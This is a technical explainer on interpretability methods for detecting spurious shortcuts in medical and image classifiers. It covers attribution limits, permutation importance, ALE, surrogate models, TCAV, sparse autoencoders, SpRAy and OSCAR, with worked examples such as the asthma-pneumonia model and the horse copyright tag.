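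Practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of them, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This training changes the model, so it can't settle what an existing model does. The methods can also agree on a wrong answer. Developers do better to decide what they want to know and then choose the method that measures it.

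### What attributions can't reveal

For some questions, even a perfectly computed attribution is no help. Suppose part of a model's score depends on the brightness of a marker, on a scale from 0 to 10. The baseline is 0 and the marker on this film has a brightness of 6. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Added at 0 | Added at 4 | Added at 6 | Added at 8 | Attribution at 6 | Effect of brightening the marker slightly |
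|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Score rises |
| Plateau | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No change |
| Peak | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Score falls |

A complete method, whose attributions add up to the change from the baseline, has to give the marker 3 in every case. The attribution therefore can't show whether brightening the marker would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

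Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood being studied, and that the family of possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks do.

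Under those conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at deciding between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as "sensitive to the marker" and "insensitive". Any such rule's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of each kind that it is guaranteed to identify correctly, add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

This guarantee covers the worst case over all the models in the family, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions against the networks' real responses to small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. But the image tests treated each pixel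 as a separate feature, so they don't measure how well a map locates a marker that covers thousands of pixels.

The theorem leaves several questions answerable. A gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, and for a linear model all of these methods work. An attribution of 3 is also a correct answer to a different question, namely how much the marker adds compared with a black one. (When features interact, even this fails. In the fracture model with an interaction, the marker's Shapley value was 2, but removing it from a film with a break lowered the score by only 1.)

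The most dependable approach is to query the model directly. To find out whether a score responds to a marker's brightness, the developer can try *n* random brightness levels within a range δ. Suppose the score can't change faster than a rate *L*, and she wants to detect any change of at least ε. If she reports a dependence only when she sees such a change, she never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting a real one is at least

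1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(*L*δ) is 0.1, 22 queries give a 90% chance. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features varied independently. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues' example needs about 20,000 queries. Fading the whole marker at once takes far fewer.

### Where, not what

Even a faithful heat map shows only which pixels mattered. If the map highlights the bone, the network might be using the break, the bone's density or the scanner's noise, since all three occupy the same pixels. A network that detects breaks and one that detects scanner noise could therefore produce identical maps.

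The deletion test can't separate these explanations, because deleting a patch of bone removes the crack, the density and the noise together. The developer has to change one property and keep the others fixed. She could add another scanner's noise to the film, or retouch the crack without changing the surrounding bone. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* similarly distinguishes attribution methods, which show where a model responds, from methods that test named concepts or search for the smallest change that reverses a decision.

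da Silva's maps have this limit even though they look medically convincing. They consistently highlighted large, irregular, overlapping cell nuclei, which pathologists also treat as signs of cancer. Some of those nuclei might have belonged to dividing cells, a separate sign that pathologists count when they grade a tumour. The maps couldn't distinguish the two, and da Silva leaves the question to pathologists who can re-examine the tissue.

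## Describing a model's overall behaviour directly

A heat map covers one image, so a developer who wants to know how a network treats markers in general has to look at many maps. Other methods describe the whole model from the start. Which one she needs depends on her question:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? |
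| Partial dependence, accumulated local effects | How does the average output change as this feature varies? |
| Surrogate tree | Which simple rules give nearly the same outputs? |
| Concept testing (TCAV) | Does this concept raise the score for this class? |
| Concept catalogue | Which concepts does the network contain, and which classes use them? |

### Shuffling a feature

To compute *permutation importance*, the developer measures the model's error on a set of test cases, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and measures the error again. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a model's reliance on a feature as the resulting change in error, taken as a ratio or a difference:

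importance of *j* = error with *j* shuffled − error with *j* intact

In the simple fracture model, suppose that 30% of films show a break, that these are exactly the films with a fracture, and that 10% of films carry a marker, independently of whether they show a break. The model flags every film with a break or a marker, so its only errors are the 7% of films with a marker and no break. Shuffling the breaks raises the error rate to about 45%. Shuffling the markers leaves it at 7%, because just as many films without a break carry a marker afterwards. The marker therefore has zero importance, even though it causes all the model's errors.

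Now suppose that all the markers in the test set are on films with a break. The model makes no errors until the shuffle moves markers onto unbroken films, and then it gets 7% wrong, so the marker now has an importance of 7 percentage points even though the model is the same. A developer looking for shortcuts should therefore run the test on data where the shortcut works, or measure the change in the model's outputs instead of its errors.

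Shuffling also creates impossible cases, as marginal replacement does. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation methods mislead when a flexible model has learned from correlated features. One alternative is to train a second model without the feature and compare how well the two perform. But if the department can stand in for the marker, the second model will do just as well, even if the first relied heavily on markers.

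Two equally accurate models can also rely on different features. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore propose reporting the range of a feature's importance across all well-performing models of a given type. If the range for the marker includes zero, at least one of those models does not rely on it.

### Plotting the average response

Permutation importance gives no direction. For that, the developer can set the feature to a value *z* in every case, average the model's outputs, and repeat for other values of *z*. The resulting curve shows the feature's *partial dependence*:

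PD(*z*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ *f*(*z*, other features of case *i*)

The average can hide a lot. Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of films. Technicians at hospital A mark films that they suspect show a fracture, and technicians at hospital B mark films that a radiologist has already cleared. A model that knows the hospital predicts these risks of fracture:

| | Without marker | With marker |
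|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 40% |
| Hospital B | 40% | 20% |
| Partial dependence (average) | 30% | 30% |

The partial dependence is flat, although the marker doubles the predicted risk at one hospital and halves it at the other. If hospital A had supplied three quarters of the films, the curve would have risen from 25% to 35%. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each film, shows the two opposite effects. Permutation importance also detects them. If the predictions match the true rates and half of each hospital's films carry a marker, shuffling the markers raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.22.

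Partial dependence is a form of marginal replacement, so correlated features again lead to impossible cases. To calculate the plot's value at age 90, the developer sets every patient's age to 90, including patients with the bone density of a 20-year-old. Averaging only over patients who are about 90 avoids these cases but has the drawback of conditional replacement, because the plotted effect of age then includes the effect of their thinner bones.

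Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a remedy that uses small steps, called *accumulated local effects* (ALE). *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which applies the method to a model of patients' risk over time, describes the procedure:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the output with the feature at the top of the interval and at the bottom, leaving the other features as they are, and take the difference.
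3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval upwards.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average is zero.

With boundaries *q*₀, *q*₁, … and *n*ₖ cases in interval *k*, the height of the curve at the top of interval *m* is

ALE(*q*ₘ) = Σₖ₌₁ᵐ (1/*n*ₖ) × Σᵢ [ *f*(*q*ₖ, others) − *f*(*q*ₖ₋₁, others) ] − constant

where the inner sum covers the cases in interval *k*. If the score rises by an average of 1 between ages 60 and 70, by 2 between 70 and 80, and not at all between 80 and 90, the curve runs 0, 1, 3, 3 before the shift. No patient's age changes by more than ten years. The method is also cheap, since it needs two queries per case, whereas a partial dependence curve with 20 points needs 20.

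ALE still averages over patients, so its curve would be flat in the two-hospital example too. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds an importance score from the same steps, because scores based on marginal and conditional replacement often differ drastically when features are correlated.

### A small tree that imitates the model

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complex one. The developer runs the complex model on many cases and trains a small decision tree to predict its outputs instead of the true outcomes. She then checks how often the two agree on new cases.

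High agreement can be misleading. For the fracture model, with markers again spread evenly, a tree with the single question "Is there a break?" agrees with the model on 93% of films. The other 7% are the films with a marker and no break, so the tree leaves out the fault the developer wants to find. Adding a second question about the marker would make the agreement perfect. Before trusting a surrogate, she should look at the cases where it disagrees with the model.

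A surrogate can also use features that the model doesn't. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear surrogate can't reproduce a nonlinear dependence on age, so it could use race to reduce the resulting error.

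### Asthma and pneumonia

A developer who can read the model itself doesn't need a surrogate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example of a dangerous pattern found because the model was readable.

A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate model made of readable rules and trained on the same data had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana's account for the AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered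 asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. The care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home. The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks because they couldn't tell what else a network had learned. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as removing the feature, but it might also have treated pregnancy as protective for the same reason.

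In the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve learned from the data that shows how one feature changes the risk. The last sum covers ten pairs of features, and each pair has its own heat map. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). It also learned the asthma pattern, which was visible in its second graph.

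Ordinary testing couldn't have exposed the problem, because patients with asthma in the test set had received the same intensive care. A local explanation would have shown it only for a patient with asthma, as one contribution among dozens. The graph applies to every patient, and a doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can see that it slopes the wrong way. A partial dependence plot of a neural network might well have shown the same slope, but the plot is an average, and a developer couldn't have told from it how much the effect varied between patients. This model calculates its predictions directly from its graphs.

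Caruana and colleagues suggest that the developer can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero over the training data, deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Redrawing the asthma term requires medical judgment, since the data contain little evidence about patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

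The team also found other suspicious patterns in the graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The team proposed editing those terms if further investigation confirmed this. The heart-rate graph looked strange because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which turned out to mean "normal or not measured".

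Whether the asthma term is an error depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

Even this kind of model becomes hard to read as it grows. The model for a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues gave local explanations instead of trying to examine every term. For each of three patients, they listed the terms that contributed most to the prediction.

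### Whether to insist on readable models

Besides criticising post hoc explanations, Rudin supports her argument for readable models by comparing COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information, with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS and the list have similar error rates on the Broward County data.

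The short list also has practical advantages. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, a judge could see the omission and allow for it.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect readable models to often be accurate enough. Many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy on a finite dataset, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. She presents this as a conjecture, and finding the simple model can be computationally hard. On this basis, she proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to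 report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. People rely on doctors' explanations, which often don't match how the doctors reached their judgments. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw heat maps. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that local explanations can reveal details that a global understanding misses, if researchers validate them.

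These replies support using explanations alongside a doctor's own judgment. They give less support for a developer using explanations to check whether a model relies on a marker, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations.

Rudin's position is harder to apply to images, because a short list of pixels explains nothing and there is no agreed definition of a readable image model. Her answer is the prototype network in *This Looks Like That* (2018). During training, the network picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by measuring how closely its parts resemble the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from, though harder to train. A developer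 could look through the prototypes of a fracture detector of this kind for a printed letter.

But the network measures similarity between its own internal numbers. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that two image parts can score as similar without sharing anything a person would recognise. So the developer may misunderstand the similarities being added, even though she can read the sum.

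### Testing a concept

For an ordinary image network, the developer can test a concept that she chooses herself. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced *TCAV*, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether markers matter to the class "fracture", she:

1. collects images that show markers, and a set of random images;
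2. runs both sets through the network and records the values at one layer;
3. trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values, and takes the direction *v* perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the markers;
4. computes, for each fracture film *x*, the slope of the fracture score *h* as the layer's values move in that direction.

The slope is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*x*) · *v*, and the TCAV score is the share of fracture films for which it is positive:

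TCAV = (number of fracture films with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of fracture films)

In a layer with two values, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a slope of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The slope is positive, so the film counts. If 80 films out of 100 count, the score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of each slope, so a high score can come from a tiny effect. Because the method uses gradients, it can miss a marker on films where the model's output is already saturated.

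Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Researchers used TCAV to test two widely used networks and found that stripes mattered for "zebra", as expected, but the concept "female" also mattered for "apron". Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered for "dumbbell". They also tried the method on networks whose behaviour they could check, by printing captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras and varying how often the caption was right. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the caption. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates.

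TCAV helped explain an error in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2), and a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 had a high TCAV score for level 1. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

The direction may represent more than the intended concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with related concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. If all the example markers come from emergency films, the vector may partly represent the emergency department. If the markers are all in the top left corner, the vector may not work for one at the bottom right. *This Looks Like Those* (2023), which favours prototype networks, adds that a network may not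 keep a concept's examples together, in which case the vector is meaningless.

### Cataloguing a network's concepts

TCAV can't find a cue that the developer hasn't thought of. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead label the individual neurons in a network. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. It passes the crops to a second network, such as CLIP, that gives similar vectors to pictures and the words that describe them. The average of about 30 of these vectors represents the neuron. The developer can then search the neurons for "watermark", or compare every neuron with a list of valid and spurious concepts. A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation estimates how much each neuron contributes to a class.

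Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the class "ox", the network used neurons for horns and fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The team found some of these by manually inspecting neurons that matched nothing on the list of expected concepts. They then generated pictures of the spurious concepts without an ox. A single concept rarely caused an error, but with all three together, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

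The network used some spurious or background concept in all 26 further classes examined, such as snow for "shovel" or a child for "screwdriver". These classes are not necessarily all unreliable, because a neuron can contribute without changing the answer.

A network trained to detect melanoma had neurons that responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. It used plasters and red skin as evidence against melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20%. The network must have been detecting redness with other neurons too.

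One neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's values *a* as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*z* = max(0, *Wa* + *b*), *â* = *Dz*

Each column of *D* is a dictionary entry, and *z* gives the strength of each entry. Training minimises the difference between *a* and *â* while keeping most of *z* at zero. Researchers first used these dictionaries widely on language models, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended them to several kinds of image model. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten entries could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping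 & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a dictionary for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to automate the search for spurious concepts.

An entry that is active on the right part of an image may still have little effect on the decision. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a network that identifies aircraft. Blurring the regions where chosen entries were active weakened the network's evidence more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the entries themselves had a much smaller effect and didn't change any of the network's final predictions.

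Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a related kind of dictionary that also records how concepts in earlier layers feed into later ones. Its weights are the same for every image, so they give a global map of the network, although the team adjusts them for how often two concepts are active together. Replacing the ten most heavily weighted concepts for a class with their average values cut one network's accuracy from 60% to 22%, but replacing ten random concepts didn't reduce it.

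To find spurious cues automatically, Chen, Li and Peng look for concepts that have a large weight for a class but rarely appear in its images. This identified graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had found by human inspection. The method mainly covers one type of layer and captures attention only indirectly, and a person still has to work out what each concept is.

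The search rule has a more serious weakness for medical images. A cue that accompanies most examples of a class, like the snow behind every wolf, has a large weight and appears often, so the method classes it as legitimate. Chen, Li and Peng reduce this risk by combining images from three collections. If a hospital had only its own films, and most of the fracture films had markers, the method would list the marker as valid evidence.

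## Combining many local explanations into a picture of the model

A developer can compute a heat map for each of 10,000 films, but looking at every map for ten seconds would take her almost 28 hours, and she would probably stop noticing oddities long before the end. Looking at a handful is quicker but can mislead her, especially if she picks maps that look clear or striking. She can instead choose her cases more carefully, or have a program combine the explanations before she looks.

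### Choosing cases to inspect

If a cue appears in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* random cases all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once, an analyst needs to examine 14 cases if it appears in 20% of all cases, 29 if it appears in 10%, and 299 if it appears in 1%.

Confident errors are a better place to start than random films. The simple fracture model errs only on films with a marker and no break, so she would see ten markers in ten errors, compared with an average of one in ten random films. Confidence matters because a borderline error may just reflect a poor image, while a confident one means that something in the film counted strongly towards the wrong answer.

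Errors are no help if the cue works on the test data. If every marked test film also has a break, the model makes no errors at all, so she also has to look for correct answers that the model reached for bad reasons. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a ratio that could help her find them:

μ = average relevance per pixel outside the object's box / average relevance per pixel inside it

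Both averages include only pixels with positive relevance under layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The team used the ratio to compare classes and models, but a developer could also sort her model's correct answers by it and check the highest first. She would need a box around the bone on every film.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing cases that repeat each other as little as possible. Their *submodular pick* first scores each feature by the square root of its total absolute weight across all the LIME explanations. It then repeatedly adds the case whose explanation contributes the highest total score from features not yet covered. This suits text, where a word such as "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but patches from different photographs have no such natural match.

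### Adding up SHAP values

Tables of patient data don't have this problem, since "age" means the same thing in every row. Lundberg and colleagues therefore built global explanations of tree models by computing SHAP values for every case and combining them feature by feature.

In the simple fracture model, with breaks on 30% of films and markers on 10%, the SHAP values measured against the average film are:

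| Feature | Value if present | Value if absent | Average size, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 2.8 | −1.2 | 1.68 |
| Marker | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.54 |

The signed values for each feature average exactly zero because they measure departures from the average film. Developers therefore average the absolute values. By that measure, the break matters about three times as much as the marker, so the ranking again hides the fault.

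A *summary plot* restores this information. It has a row for each feature, and each row has a dot for every film, placed by its SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. In the marker's row, nine dots in ten cluster at −0.3 and the rest are far to the right at 2.7, almost as far as the dots for the breaks. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, the medical tests that dominated a few predictions produced similar thin tails.

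A *dependence plot* shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the dots at a single value spread out vertically, the feature's effect depends on other features. In the fracture model with an interaction, a marker contributes about 2.4 on a film without a break and 1.5 on a film with one. Colouring the dots by whether the film has a break would show the reason for the spread. In the mortality model, the same kind of plot showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

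### Clustering heat maps with SpRAy

The obvious equivalent for images is to average the heat maps pixel by pixel. This works if the cue stays in one place, but an average can't show whether the model used two cues together or each on different images. Lapuschkin and colleagues' method, *SpRAy* (spectral relevance analysis), sorts the maps into groups instead. The developer:

1. computes an LRP heat map for every image of interest, such as all the horses;
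2. shrinks the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to noise;
3. measures how similar the maps are to each other and groups them by *spectral clustering*;
4. uses the gaps between successive eigenvalues to judge how many distinct groups there are, and looks at examples from each.

The program clusters the maps and not the photographs, because two similar photographs may get the same label for different reasons.

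For the third step, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe a common recipe. Each map is linked to its nearest neighbours, and the strength of a link between maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ is exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 for similar maps and close to 0 for very different ones. If *S* is the table of link strengths and *D* is a diagonal table of each map's total, the program computes the eigenvalues of

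*L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*

where *I* is the identity matrix. If the maps fall into completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. In practice the groups are loosely linked. Suppose two maps highlight a horse and two highlight a tag, with links of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The large jump after the second suggests two groups, and the eigenvector for 0.33 has one sign for the horse maps and the other for the tag maps.

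### The horse and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the edge patterns in small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models were almost equally good at ranking horse photographs above the rest, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

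The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about 20% of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed the tags when compiling the collection. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse when the team edited the tag out of a photograph, and it classified a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

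People spotted the tag by looking at individual heat maps, so this example doesn't show that SpRAy can discover an unknown cue. SpRAy did recover the tag without being given any information about it, by sorting the horse heat maps into four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, hurdles and other riding scenery, and tags on wide photographs.

Using SpRAy, the team discovered that the neural network had learned to treat padding at the edges of images as evidence of an aeroplane. The network needed square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain strip of blue sky. The team had missed the problem when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, but they looked again because the clusters for "aeroplane" were unusually distinct. Changing the padding strongly affected the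 network's output.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections. It plots each map in two dimensions, using the map's values in the eigenvectors, so a person can look for unusual groups without relying on the eigenvalues alone.

### Where SpRAy struggles

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy for a harder task. They trained networks on nine dataset versions with known shortcuts, then used SpRAy to label which images contained the shortcut, because most of the repair methods they were comparing need such labels. Eight of the versions had only 800 training images and 200 validation images. The smallest group in these versions, the images that broke the usual pattern, had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

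The method produced usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions. It failed on both versions of a dataset in which gender predicted hair colour, probably because gender shows in many details at once, such as beards, makeup and the shape of the chin. It also failed on one version with a watermark and one in which the colour of tissue slides revealed which hospital they came from.

Small groups are a problem for the clustering. If the program links each map to its ten nearest neighbours, a map in a group of eight can link to only seven others in the group, so its other three links must lead outside it.

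Even the successes took extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender tried different layers, numbers of eigenvalues and clustering algorithms, and inspected plots by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have repeated the results. This is the more serious problem, because a developer looking for unknown cues can't tell which settings are right.

But most developers don't need to label every image. One odd cluster is enough to raise suspicion, even if a third of its members don't belong in it. Delzer and Bender also point out that SpRAy has an advantage over inspecting heat maps by eye because it can cluster attributions from a deeper layer, where the network may represent colour and texture separately even though they cover the same pixels.

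A model that uses the same shortcut on every image of a class may produce only one cluster. The developer should therefore look at the largest cluster as well as the strange ones.

### Totals for named parts

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that SpRAy groups maps by the position of the highlighted areas rather than by what they show. A watermark that appeared in different corners of different images would produce several clusters. The tag on the horse photographs had already produced two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

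Their *Segment Attribution Tables* collect the attribution under names instead. A second network, which can outline objects from a written prompt, marks parts of each image such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The table records each part's total attribution and its average per pixel:

average for a part = sum of the attribution inside its outline / number of pixels inside it

The program then drops the sign of the average and ranks the parts within each image. Because it drops the sign after averaging, a part with both positive and negative pixels gets a low score. Finally, it combines the rows with the same name across all images, wherever the part appeared.

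In a controlled test with watermarked images, the watermark had the highest average attribution, 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane. The segmentation network found the watermark in 247 of 250 images, and the watermark's average rank in those images was 1.92.

Averaging a region's attribution over its pixels, instead of totaling it, makes small cues easier to find but also makes them look more influential than they are. If a marker of 2,000 pixels receives 20% of a film's attribution and a bone of 100,000 pixels receives the other 80%, the bone has the larger total, but the marker's average per pixel is 12.5 times as high.

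Averaging ranks across images can also hide the importance of parts that appear in only a few of them. Hinns and Martens tried their method on 100 photographs of chihuahuas. The dog's tongue was visible in 14 photographs, where its average rank was 2.93. When they ranked the tongue last in the other 86, its average fell to 8.67, near the bottom of the twelve parts. The average rank of a watermark on 14% of images would fall in the same way, so they report both figures along with the number of images.

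Hinns and Martens got the part names for the ordinary classes by asking ChatGPT for twelve typical parts and editing the list. A list of a chihuahua's typical parts won't include a watermark, and a developer who adds "watermark" already suspects that cue. The segmentation network can choose its own parts instead, but it still can't outline a difference in sharpness or the colour cast of a whole slide.

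### Comparing three models with OSCAR

Sometimes the developer suspects a fact about the patient or the hospital, but doesn't know how it shows in the image. She may suspect that a fracture detector recognises the emergency department, for example, without knowing about the markers. *OSCAR*, from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tests such a suspicion by comparing three models:

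- The *tested model* is the one under suspicion.
- The *balanced model* does the same task, but its developers trained it on data in which the suspected attribute doesn't predict the answer.
- The *attribute model* predicts the attribute itself from the same images.

If the tested model relies on the attribute, its heat maps should resemble the attribute model's more closely than the balanced model's do.

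To compare models, the developer divides every image into the same regions, using a grid, outlines derived from the images' edges, or an anatomical atlas. For each model and image, she averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions, with 1 as the most important. She then takes each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one profile per model. Ranks make the models comparable even if one produces much larger attributions than another.

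She then fits a straight line that predicts the tested model's ranks from the balanced model's, and keeps the *residuals*, the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. She does the same for the attribute model. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is the *partial correlation*:

ρ = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *z*(tested, region) × *z*(attribute, region)

where *n* is the number of regions and *z* is a residual after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the balanced model's profile predicts that the corner with the marker will rank about 50th in both other models, but it ranks 5th in the tested model and 3rd in the attribute model. Both residuals are strongly negative, so their product is positive and raises ρ. Plotting each region's product gives a map of where the agreement comes from.

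For a *permutation test*, the program shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled profiles agree at least as strongly as the real ones. It also resamples the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

Achara and colleagues trained the models they tested on deliberately imbalanced data. Their 10,000 training X-rays from CheXpert included 4,975 women with fluid around the lungs and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 women without fluid and 25 men with it. They used the same numbers for blond hair and gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For Alzheimer's disease, they used similarly imbalanced brain scans from ADNI, a long-running research project.

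| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 |

The ranges cover two network designs and several ways of dividing the images. The single figure for ADNI comes from one design and an atlas of 95 brain regions.

High correlations on such extreme data would mean little if balanced data produced them too. The team therefore added more of the rare combinations until they made up 40% of the training set. The correlation fell towards zero on CheXpert and became negative on CelebA. By contrast, a simple classifier could read a person's sex from the network's internal values almost regardless of the balance. For one design on CheXpert, its AUC was 0.92 with the most lopsided training data and 0.91 with balanced data. A network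 can evidently contain information about sex without relying on it much, and OSCAR came closer to measuring the reliance. (Reliance on sex is also a question of fairness.)

The maps for CelebA highlighted the lower part of the face when the model was most biased, and more of the hair as the data became balanced. On chest X-rays, the highlighted regions were scattered. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue might be responsible, but warn that this human explanation may not match what the networks do.

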